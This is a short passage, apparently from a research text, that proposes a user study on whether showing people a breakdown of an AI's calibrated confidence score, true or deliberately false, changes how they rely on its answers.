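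A direct test would show two groups of people the same answers and the same calibrated composite score, but show only one group how much each signal contributed to the score. It should record how often people followed correct answers, recovered from wrong ones and looked for outside evidence. A third group could see the same score with a false breakdown, to test whether people respond to the information in a breakdown or only to its presence.
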